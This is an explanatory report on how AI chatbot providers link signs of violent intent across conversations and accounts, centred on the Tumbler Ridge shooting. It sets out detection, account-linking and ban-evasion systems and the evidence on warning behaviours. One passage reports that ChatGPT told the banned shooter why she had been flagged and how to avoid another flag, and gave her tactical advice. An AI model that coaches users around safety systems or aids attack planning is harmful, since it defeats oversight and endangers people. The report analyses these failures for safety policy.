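# How AI services link signs of violent intent across conversations and accounts

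## Why a single conversation can be too little evidence

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, check what people type for signs that someone intends to hurt others. Most of these checks cover a single message or conversation. But people use chatbots for months or years, and the signs of a planned attack may be spread across many conversations, sometimes across several accounts. Linking these signs means working out which ones concern the same person and what they indicate together.

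Eight months before the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI flagged and banned the suspect without telling the police, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The company made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026).

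Here, a *session* is one conversation with an AI service, from first message to last. An *account* is the registered identity under which the service stores a person's sessions. A *signal* is any observation that raises or lowers the likelihood of violent intent. A stated grievance or a question about a possible target raises it, while a remark that the user is writing a crime novel may lower it.

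### Three sessions that look harmless

In early March, a hypothetical user tells a chatbot that the manager who fired him ruined his life, and gives the manager's name and workplace. In mid-April, the user asks when a certain office building closes and which entrance the staff use. In late May, he asks how long the waiting period is for buying a rifle in his state.

Many people who lose a job write something like the first message. Couriers ask about entrances, and hunters ask about waiting periods. A reviewer who saw only one of these sessions would be right to take no action. Without the March session, though, the reviewer couldn't know that the building in the April session is the manager's workplace, and the rifle question is more worrying after both. The man may still be a hunter who also has belongings to collect, so the combination justifies only a closer look.

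OpenAI gives the same reason in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) for carrying some information from one conversation to the next: a later request may look benign on its own but raise concern when combined with an earlier one.

Most safety checks stop at the end of a session, partly because the chatbot usually works from only one session at a time. A language model uses the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at once, and a new session normally starts with that window empty except for whatever the service deliberately carries over. A safety check that runs alongside the model can most easily use the same text. It also has to be quick because the user is waiting for a reply, and rereading months of conversation before each answer would be slow and expensive.

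Isak and Dressman (2026) found in *Magnet* that most research on detecting abuse also examines only one message or one session, although the same person is behind the sessions. They focus on users who deliberately split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. The invented user above hides nothing and brings up different things on different days, but a check limited to one session misses him for the same reason it misses them.

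Anthropic concludes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a company has to store data for a while to compare sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. Its examples are mostly cyberattacks and stolen credentials. They support the general point about patterns, but they don't measure how often a would-be attacker's conversations contain such patterns.

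### How a chatbot differs from a social platform

Social platforms have looked for violent threats for much longer than AI services have, and some of what they learned carries over. But on a social platform, anyone who sees a threat on a public feed can report it, and the recipient of a private message may be alarmed and report it too. A conversation with a chatbot normally has only one human participant, so no other user can report it unless that person shares it.

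This means automated systems do nearly all of the first detection. For example, Anthropic retains business data from its most capable models, but by default no employee can read the conversations, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A person gets access only through a controlled route, such as after an automated system has flagged the content. If the automated system misses something in these conversations, probably no human will ever catch it.

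Parents of teenagers are a partial exception. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents who have connected their account to their child's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. The alert comes after the company has acted, and parents cannot read the conversations.

Because chats are private, users also tell chatbots things they would not post, which makes the conversations more revealing and reading them more intrusive. OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions" to explain why it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, though it kept that option open for threats to others.

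The last difference is that a chatbot replies to the user, while a social platform mostly decides whether to leave a post up. Within seconds, before any employee knows of the case, the chatbot can refuse to give a detail, try to calm the user down or point them to help. Its reply can also draw out more information. A user who is calmly asked about a rifle may explain that it is for deer season, or may say something more alarming.

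### What the provider has on file

Linking depends on records. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company collects from ordinary users:

- account details, including name, contact information, date of birth and payment information
- prompts, along with uploaded files, images, audio and video
- log and device data, such as the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser, device identifiers and times of use
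- a general location, which OpenAI infers from information like the IP address

Anthropic's reporting on government requests separates content (prompts and replies) from non-content data, such as a name or an email address. Content is the main evidence of what a person may intend, but non-content data is often better evidence that two accounts belong to the same person.

The records have gaps, though some are smaller than users might think. When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it has safety, legal or similar reasons to keep it longer. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not stop the company from using limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

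In many countries people can use ChatGPT without an account. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, they can have only one conversation at a time and lose access to it when they start another. OpenAI may still have the text, since by default it uses such chats for training, but it has no registered identity to link one visit to the next. It still receives an IP address and browser details, though people in the same household, library or office may share those.

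Many people also use OpenAI's models through apps that other firms build. OpenAI's direct customer is then the developer, so an app with a million users can look like one very busy account. OpenAI's developer guide recommends a "safety identifier", a stable code for each user that the developer makes by scrambling an email address or internal ID. The code is optional, and it carries over between sessions or OpenAI interfaces only if the developer sends it again. The guide mentions only suspicious biology and chemistry requests as current grounds for restricting an identifier, so it is unclear how much the codes help in cases of violent intent.

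For some business customers, AI services have almost no stored data to link across conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request, and compatible safety systems judge each interaction individually. OpenAI is now testing automated checks across related interactions that would give its staff only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic, by contrast, began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models in June 2026, though its *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers.

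This last gap probably matters less for a lone attacker than for organised hacking, because a person with a private grievance is more likely to use an ordinary consumer plan, where Anthropic already kept conversations. The length of the retention window still matters wherever one applies. The invented user's sessions are more than 30 days apart, so a 30-day store would never hold two of them at once unless the earlier one had already been flagged for longer retention.

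### Three kinds of linking

Linking sessions from one account is the simplest case, because the login already connects them. But families do share logins, so the sessions may come from different people. The main difficulty is deciding which remarks from March should still count in May, and how much.

Before combining records from several accounts, a company has to judge whether the accounts belong to the same person or group, which is called *account linking*. (OpenAI also uses the term for the voluntary connection between a parent's account and a teenager's.) Companies need this judgement most for detecting *ban evasion*, when a banned person uses the service through another account. A *false merge* is the error of linking accounts that belong to different people. It can attribute one person's threats to another and make the combined record look more alarming than either person's own.

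Signs of violent intent may also be spread across different companies. The Decoder reported that the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge case had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox and alarmed OpenAI staff with her ChatGPT use. To connect such signs, one company has to give another information about a user, and the second has to match it to the right account. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, the company receives information from "trusted security and safety partners" and may share personal data with "industry peers" to protect the public. The policy does not show how often companies exchange information about violent users, or whether they do so at all.

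### From signal to referral

A case that goes the whole way passes through seven steps.

1. A user writes or does something that counts as a signal.
2. An automated system sets a *flag*, a mark on the session or account that calls for further examination. Among the tools that OpenAI lists in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) are blocklists, reasoning models and classifiers, which are programs that sort or score text, for instance by how likely it is to be harmful.
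3. *Aggregation* combines signals from several sessions. One instrument for this is OpenAI's *safety summary*, a short, temporary note that carries safety-relevant facts from one ChatGPT conversation to later ones.
4. Account linking brings in other accounts that appear to belong to the same person.
5. In human review, trained staff read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for deeper investigation.
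6. The company responds. It can ban the user, including on other accounts. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings.
7. The company makes a *referral*, a report about a user that it sends to the police on its own initiative. Its test for doing so is the *referral threshold*. For OpenAI in April 2026 this was an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

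Real cases need not follow this order. The chatbot may respond by refusing a request long before anyone reviews the account. Aggregation can also come before the flag, when no single session is alarming enough to trigger one. The search for other accounts may begin only after a ban. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser scheme with two parts, detection and response, and suggests restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. Counting how often a user triggers them is a simple form of aggregation.

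Referrals are easy to confuse with police requests, in which the authorities approach the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. Those requests cover every kind of investigation, and the authorities already had a reason to make them, whereas a referral may be the first time the police hear of someone.

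### Four numbers for judging a flag

Whether this works depends on quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom intend violence. The figures here are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

The *base rate* is the share of all users who intend violence before anyone considers a signal. Here it is 1 in 100,000.

A signal's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the signal is from a user who intends violence than from one who does not. If 40% of users who intend violence describe a grievance against a named person, and 2% of other users do, the ratio is 20. If the company knows nothing else about a user, this signal raises the chance of violent intent from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000, so even after this large increase the user is almost certainly harmless.

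Suppose the service combines several signals and flags 800 accounts, 8 of which belong to people who intend violence. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 8 out of 800, or 1%. The combined flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, far higher than that of any single remark, but 99 of every 100 people behind the flagged accounts have no violent plan. A stricter setting might flag only 50 accounts, 5 of them real. Precision would rise to 10%, but the system would miss half of the real cases.

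## The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her in June 2025, when she was 17. The failures came after this detection, when OpenAI banned her without a referral and then missed a second account she opened.

### The first account

The June flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Unlike the invented user with the rifle question, she wrote things that were alarming in themselves. The case is therefore weak evidence about faint signals that become worrying only in combination, but much better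 evidence about what a company does once it has a strong signal.

Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the account warranted a referral to the police, as Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained to the Canadian government. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

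OpenAI could ban her on the evidence of her messages alone, because it only had to show that she had broken its rules. A referral under the threshold of the time also required reviewers who had never met her to judge from those messages what she would do and how soon.

But the two decisions also affect each other. Once OpenAI had closed the account, it could no longer see whether her messages were getting worse, unless it recognised her when she came back. The police could have checked on her in person, but OpenAI had given them no reason to. If a company bans someone over talk of mass killing and tells nobody, it relies heavily on its ability to recognise that person if they return.

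### The second account and the attack

She opened a second account after she was banned. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, including people banned over violence, but it missed her. O'Leary did not say when she opened the second account or why the system failed.

On 10 February she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which she had once attended, and killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were hurt.

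The Canadian Press (2026) reported on 20 February that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices much of British Columbia, only after the attack. The company discovered the attacker's second account after the police had publicly named her, and reported the account to them.

Within about two weeks of learning her name, OpenAI had found an account that its detection system had missed for months. O'Leary did not explain what tied the account to her. If it was a name or an email address already on file, an automated comparison of the two accounts might have found the match much earlier. If employees had to read the conversations to work out who had written them, a simple automated check might never have found it.

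### OpenAI's letter of 26 February

Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She said that, based on what the company could see when it banned the account in June 2025, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

She then wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police "if it were discovered today". She explained that the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing in the preceding months to refine its criteria. The new criteria account for users who may be close to violence but never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT.

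OpenAI was saying that the same facts would lead to a different result under a later rule, not that the June decision was wrong. The company also knew by then what she had gone on to do, and hindsight makes ambiguous messages look clear. Still, if the first account alone is enough for a referral under the newer criteria, then the obstacle in June was the threshold or how people applied it, and OpenAI did not need a second account or months of further conversations to justify calling the police.

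O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so some of the new criteria may already have been in force while Van Rootselaar was using her second account. If so, OpenAI could have referred her before the attack, either by noticing that account or by reviewing the cases of people it had banned under the old criteria. O'Leary mentioned no such review, and without one, the looser criteria would not affect cases the company had already closed.

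OpenAI promised to strengthen its detection of repeat violators who evade bans, giving priority to the highest-risk offenders. It also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems detect potential violence, and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Prioritising is probably the most useful promise, because someone banned over talk of mass killing deserves a more thorough search than someone banned for spam. But the letter contains no error rates, deadlines or technical details, so outsiders can't use it to check whether detection has improved.

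### The apology and the Mother Jones investigation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter that the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published on 24 April. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account banned in June. He did not mention the second account.

The public still knew little about what the shooter had typed into ChatGPT. On 24 September, Mother Jones published an investigation by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman. The Canadian news site The Tyee republished it on 3 November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of her ChatGPT history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter (*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

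He said OpenAI closed the first account because she had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a famous, real shopping mall (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). The Roblox simulation she allegedly built was also set in a mall. OpenAI and Roblox may therefore each have held a version of the same fantasy, although it is unclear which she produced first.

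Follman also reported that she told ChatGPT, from the second account, what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and advised her on how to avoid another flag. If that is accurate, the product undermined the company's own safety systems, and the second account contained a direct statement that its user had lost an earlier one. That clue did not depend on matching email addresses or devices. Many harmless people complain to a chatbot about a lost account, so such a remark proves little by itself, but alongside discussions of mass killing it would have been a good reason to look for the earlier account.

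Follman told Vennavally-Rao that the two accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killings, and talk of becoming notorious. The shooter had also uploaded graphic images of deadly violence and self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests but still gave her tactical advice. On the day of the attack, she asked it when shootings occur during school hours. A second Mother Jones report in November alleged that the chatbot had also helped her with 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

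Follman's sources are anonymous. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account, a question central to the case.

OpenAI has said that it was not aware of that account until after the shooting. Perhaps no system flagged it, or a system did and nobody followed up, or a reviewer looked at it without knowing whose it was and mistook a second offence for a first. The third explanation fits OpenAI's statement only if "aware" is read loosely, but it can't be ruled out. The first problem would call for better classifiers, the second for more or faster reviewers, and the third for better account linking.

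### Who decided against a police report?

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Thirty more people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September, and the government of British Columbia is also suing. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence, among other things, and their account of June 2025 is more damaging to OpenAI than the company's own.

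The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. According to the September complaints, the global affairs team overruled that recommendation. Chris Lehane, who leads that team, is responsible for OpenAI's public relations and political relationships. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it is true but do not know it first-hand.

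Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that political or public relations factors play no part in such cases.

In the remarks that Bond quotes, Kwon does not deny that investigators wanted to call the police. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that some safety staff wanted to, so employees probably disagreed. The remaining dispute is over whether the investigations team as a whole recommended a report, who had the final word, and why that person decided against it.

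The answer affects how much difference better linking could have made. If trained investigators already thought the evidence was sufficient and a superior overruled them, more information about the user might not have changed the decision. It could have changed the decision if the investigators were divided because the evidence looked thin.

### The ruling on the transcripts

OpenAI and Altman tried to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled against them and ordered the logs released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the company had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. OpenAI had cited the RCMP investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for a seal and the province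 opposed one.

Corley allowed narrow redactions of conversations about making explosives or other weapons, and the parties have 14 days to meet about how to file those conversations under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact potential sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

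She also called a blanket seal inappropriate because media coverage had already made many of the conversations public. That lends some support to Follman's reporting, since she was ruling on the real logs and would have had little reason to write this if the published excerpts did not match them.

The logs should let outsiders judge how alarming each account was and whether a reader could have told that the same person used both. The public version may understate the danger because it will omit the weapons conversations. The chats also won't show which messages triggered a flag or what employees said to each other in June 2025. Some of that may be in OpenAI's internal records. The company is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

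### Admitted, alleged and unknown

| | OpenAI admits | Others allege or report | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First account** | It flagged, reviewed and banned the account, and did not tell the police | Investigators recommended a police report and executives refused | Who made the final decision, and why |
| **Second account** | Its system for repeat violators missed the account | The user told ChatGPT about her earlier ban | Whether any system flagged the account, and what finally tied it to her |
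| **Effect of a referral** | Altman regrets that the company did not alert the police | OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the attack | What the police would have done with a report |

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, is among those who have said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Whether he is right depends partly on what the police could have added to a report from OpenAI, and they already knew a good deal about the shooter.

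Officers had dealt with her before and had apprehended her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, according to CTV News. They had also seized guns from the family home a couple of years before the attack and returned them after the owner petitioned for them (Global News, 2026). *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes court documents in which investigators wrote that she was fascinated by firearms. They wrote this after the shooting, so it doesn't show what the local police understood in June 2025.

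The best argument that a referral would have helped is that the police and OpenAI each had information the other lacked. The police knew that a teenager had a history of mental health crises and that there were guns in her home. OpenAI knew that a user was asking about mass killing. Many people who never hurt anyone fit one of these descriptions, but far fewer fit both. A relative has also said that the police returned the guns only about a month before the attack. If so, the police still had them in June 2025, and a report from OpenAI then could have influenced the decision to return them.

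There are good reasons for doubt, though. The police had already tried two of their stronger measures, a mental health assessment and a seizure of guns, and both had only temporary effects. The two guns that police believe she used were not among those they had seized. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge school shooting suspect was 'hunting,' RCMP says* reports that Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in British Columbia, said investigators were still trying to find out how she had got one of them. *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that in September the force was still withholding details about the guns because the investigation was active. If Follman is right about the mall, the June messages would have pointed the police to the right person eight months before the attack, but to the wrong place.

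ChatGPT may not have been the only place where she discussed an attack. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man in Washington state whom they accuse of helping her plan the attack. If the accusation is true and the two were already in contact, officers following up a referral might have found messages between them.

British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will cover the role of AI, how the shooter acquired the weapons, and access to mental health services in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Because the inquest covers the police and health services as well as OpenAI, it is better placed than the lawsuits to work out what a report in June 2025 could have led to.

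## Which signs of violent intent carry information

Under OpenAI's newer criteria, a referral no longer depends on the user discussing the details of an attack, so reviewers need other signs. Most research on such signs comes from threat assessment, the practice of gathering information about someone who has raised concern to judge whether they are moving towards violence and what might stop them. The U.S. Secret Service developed the method to prevent assassinations and later adapted it for schools, and describes it in *Protecting America's Schools* (2019).

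### Eight warning behaviours

In 2012 the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed eight *warning behaviours*, which may show that a person's risk of committing planned violence is rising quickly. The definitions in this table follow *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026), and the chat examples are invented.

| Behaviour | Meaning | How it might appear in a chat |
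|---|---|---|
| **Pathway** | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | After talk of revenge, a user asks when his former boss leaves the office |
| **Fixation** | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | A user brings up the same ex-colleague for weeks, even when asking about recipes |
| **Identification** | A "warrior mentality", or identifying with soldiers, police or earlier attackers | A user writes that he and a famous school shooter are the same kind of person |
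| **Novel aggression** | A first violent act, unrelated to the plan, that tests the person's ability to be violent | A user says he punched a stranger to find out whether he could |
| **Energy burst** | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | A user who mentioned his target once a month now does so every day |
| **Leakage** | Telling a third party about an intent to be violent | A user says he warned his cousin to stay home on Friday because of what he will do |
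| **Last resort** | Growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | A user writes that they have left him no other way |
| **Direct threat** | Threatening the target directly | A user wants help wording a message that tells his ex-wife he will hurt her |

Fixation and energy burst are patterns over time, so a single message can't establish either. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services adds that the activities in an energy burst may each be fairly innocuous and usually increase in the days or weeks before an attack. A service that keeps dated sessions could measure that increase more exactly than a relative could. It is much less able to notice novel aggression, which it learns about only if the user mentions it.

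The hypothetical user who asked about an office entrance and a rifle may have shown pathway behaviour, if both questions concerned his former manager. His anger at the manager is a grievance, which threat assessors treat as a background characteristic. A grievance may explain why someone would attack, but it is little help in judging whether an attack is near.

### What attackers did beforehand

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), written for the FBI, covers 63 of the 160 public shootings that the bureau had identified in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It includes only cases whose police files contained enough background, such as interviews with relatives, and excludes shootings that looked spontaneous. Two researchers coded each file separately on 104 variables, then settled disagreements with a third.

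The shooters had shown an average of 4.7 concerning behaviours, meaning ones that had made someone around them more than minimally uneasy. Thirty-five of the 63 (56%) had leaked their intent, including seven of the eight under 18. Of the 34 shooters whose planning time the researchers could determine, 77% had planned for a week or longer.

People noticed most of the shooters' concerning behaviour offline. In 95% of cases the shooter had said something concerning, and in 86% someone had seen concerning physical actions, but in only 16% had the shooter shown concerning behaviour online. The online figure is probably out of date, and it excludes whatever the shooters read or typed in private. In 41% of cases someone had reported concerning behaviour to the police, but no bystander had reported leakage (a shooter telling others of an intent to do harm) to the police.

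The U.S. Secret Service studied 41 attacks at American schools between 2008 and 2017. All the attackers had shown concerning behaviours, and most had threatened their target or communicated their intention to attack. In 77% of the attacks at least one person knew about the plan, according to Everytown, a gun-control group that cites the study. A 2002 Secret Service study covered 37 incidents from 1974 to 2000. In most incidents other people had known about the idea or plan, but most attackers had not threatened their targets directly.

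The U.S. Secret Service has also studied 67 school attacks that students planned but did not carry out. Rave Mobile Safety's *U.S Secret Service Analysis Shows Plots Against Schools Shared Ahead of Time* reports that 50 of them were discovered because of the plotters' own communications. That share is hard to interpret, because a plot that nobody talks about is less likely to be discovered and included in the study.

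### Why these figures give no likelihood ratio

These studies estimate how often a sign appears among attackers. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we also need to know how often it appears among everyone else. The FBI found leakage in 56% of the shooters it studied. If 1% of other people say things that count as leakage, the ratio is 56 and a leak is strong evidence. If 28% do, the ratio is only 2.

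Silver and colleagues call their study "purely descriptive" and warn readers not to treat the behaviours as predictive. With few exceptions, they did not compare attackers with the general population. After a shooting, police also interview relatives and colleagues who are trying to remember anything odd about the attacker. Most people are never investigated this way, so the attackers' average of 4.7 concerning behaviours may be less unusual than it sounds.

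*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure how common the signs seen in lone-actor terrorists, people who plan or carry out an ideological attack alone, are in the general population. It surveyed 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe and compared them with 125 such terrorists. Of the 706 adults who were asked the most sensitive questions directly, 12.8% said that they had expressed a desire to hurt others, and 11.9% had engaged with propaganda by lone-actor terrorists, such as manifestos. The study found no reliable difference between the adults and the terrorists in engagement with this propaganda. Asking a chatbot to summarise a killer's manifesto is therefore weak evidence that a user intends violence.

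Ordinary respondents were more likely than the terrorists to have felt disrespected or had money problems, probably partly because the researchers collected the data differently for each group. They asked ordinary people about their lives but reconstructed the terrorists' lives from court records and news reports, which seldom mention slights or unpaid bills. These sources may also leave out some of what the terrorists read. Escalating anger and recent job loss were more common among the terrorists despite these omissions, so those differences are easier to trust.

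### Studies that compare attackers with other people

Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, argue that preparation predicts terrorist violence better than belief does. They cite interviews with 129 former radicals and extremists, 30 of whom had been violent. Of the violent interviewees, 87% had supported violence, compared with 76% of the non-violent ones. Grievances were slightly less common among the violent interviewees (73%) than among the non-violent ones (81%). The likelihood ratios are about 1.1 for support and 0.9 for grievances, so neither sign distinguishes violent extremists from non-violent ones well. Support for violence would carry more information in the general population, where it is rarer.

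The best-known instrument tested with a comparison group is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which professionals use to assess possible lone-actor terrorists. It combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. In a study by Böckler and colleagues, reviewed by Bastiaens and colleagues, the total score identified 65% of attackers and wrongly identified 5% of non-attackers, a likelihood ratio of 13. Dropping the ten characteristics and weighting the warning behaviours raised these figures to 80% and 7%, and lowered the ratio to about 11. This suggests that a detector loses little by using recent behaviour and ignoring a user's background.

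A German instrument for Islamist attacks, LATERAN-IT, gives similar results. Its developers compared 48 people who had planned or committed an attack with 52 suspects who turned out to be innocent. The instrument rated 85% of the first group and 10% of the second as high risk, a ratio of 8.5. A later study on new cases confirmed its performance. The first group had shown signs of violent intent in about 12 ways on average, through words or actions, and the second in about three. These signs appeared on average a year before the planned attack, well outside a 30-day retention window.

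The comparison groups in such studies usually consist of people who had already worried the authorities. The ratios therefore describe how well a trained assessor with a case file can sort suspects, not how well a classifier can pick out dangerous people from the chats of millions of ordinary users. MHS, the publisher of *TRAP-18*, also warns against scoring the instrument or counting indicators to set a level of risk. An automated TRAP-18 counter would go against that advice, although the researchers who tested the instrument did use total scores.

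Almond and colleagues provide figures for the individual behaviours. They surveyed 257 people, recruited online, who said they had threatened someone with violence between 2015 and 2020. Afterwards 133 of them had committed or attempted violence and 124 had not. The shares below come from the study's counts. (For most behaviours the paper prints lower percentages, because it divides by all 257 participants.)

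| Behaviour | Violent (133) | Not violent (124) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Novel aggression | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
| Identification | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Energy burst | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Pathway | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Last resort | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Fixation | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Direct threat | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

Most of these ratios are useful but modest. Direct threats barely separate the groups, partly because everyone in the sample had made some kind of threat. They might be more informative in a wider population, though 65% of the FBI's shooters had not threatened a target. Leakage has the highest ratio here, but earlier comparisons of terrorists or school shooters with non-violent people found no difference in leakage. One possible reason is that non-violent people often come to the authorities' attention because they talk about violence.

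The survey's definition of violence included shoving and spitting, and only 24 participants reported an actual or attempted homicide. Participants also described their earlier behaviour from memory, when they already knew how things had turned out. The figures are better evidence about which threats lead to some physical violence than about who will commit a mass shooting.

### Telling intent from fiction and venting

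In all these studies, someone had already established what the person did or meant. A chatbot company has to work that out from the text. A novelist may ask how a killer would feel the night before a murder, and a nurse may joke after a bad shift about murdering her manager. A new mother frightened by intrusive thoughts may write that she keeps picturing herself hurting her baby. She is asking for reassurance, but a classifier that looks for violent images and an identifiable potential victim would find both in her message. Students and journalists often ask about real attacks, and some people who are planning violence present their questions as fiction.

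*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses a sensible written rule for violent intent. It counts explicit threats, plans or wishes to physically harm others, now or in the future, and excludes fiction, games, roleplay and metaphor. But recognizing fiction can require the surrounding conversation. One of the rule's examples of real intent is an angry sentence saying that certain "swine" will die, which could equally be a line from a story when read on its own. The rule also counts spanking a child and excludes past intentions, even though a threat assessor would want to know about them. The number of messages that match the rule is therefore a poor estimate of how many users are planning an attack.

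The number of threats a system finds can depend heavily on how "threat" is defined. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), an automated tagger first marked 715 lines of speech as threats. The definition included giving orders, so many of these were ordinary commands in film dialogue. Limiting the definition to threats of violence left 129 lines. Those 129 still include fictional threats, since most of the clips came from films, web videos and news.

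Research on the narrower problem is thin. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), which tested the open models Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2, found only a few earlier studies, several of them on Urdu. Its definition of life-threatening texts includes self-harm, so success at the task would not prove that a model can recognise a planned attack. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as violent content, which makes the labels used to test models open to dispute. It also criticises earlier work for relying on models' judgements even though models struggle with offline context. Current models are much stronger than those of 2025, but they still can't tell whether the manager in a joke is a real person with reason to be afraid.

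Earlier conversations can supply some of this context, and they can lower suspicion of a user as well as raise it. A question about a fictional murder is much less worrying when it follows six months of chapter drafts. But if the victim in those drafts has the same name as the user's former boss, a reviewer has a reason to look again.

### Do chat logs add evidence or noise?

Chat logs may add evidence early enough for someone to act on it. To find out when shooters began planning, Silver and colleagues relied partly on journals and computer hard drives, which other people probably would not have seen until after the attack. A chat log may contain the same kind of material before then. It may also reveal something about people who tell nobody else, and the researchers found no leakage in 44% of the FBI's cases.

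People also ask chatbots questions, which may be more revealing than public posts. Bastiaens and colleagues describe a study of 109 violent and 268 non-violent terrorist offenders. Those who actively spread extremist content or talked to fellow extremists online were less likely to have planned or carried out an attack than those who used the internet passively. The violent offenders were the most likely to have looked up targets or methods. People may use a chatbot for that kind of research, whereas the activity on social platforms is mostly posting and talking to others.

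Text alone can also contain recognised warning signs. In *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos*, Kupper and Meloy applied the instrument to the written and spoken manifestos of 30 lone offenders. But people write manifestos to explain an attack, so the signs should be far easier to find there than in scattered chats. The sample also included only people who had planned or committed an attack.

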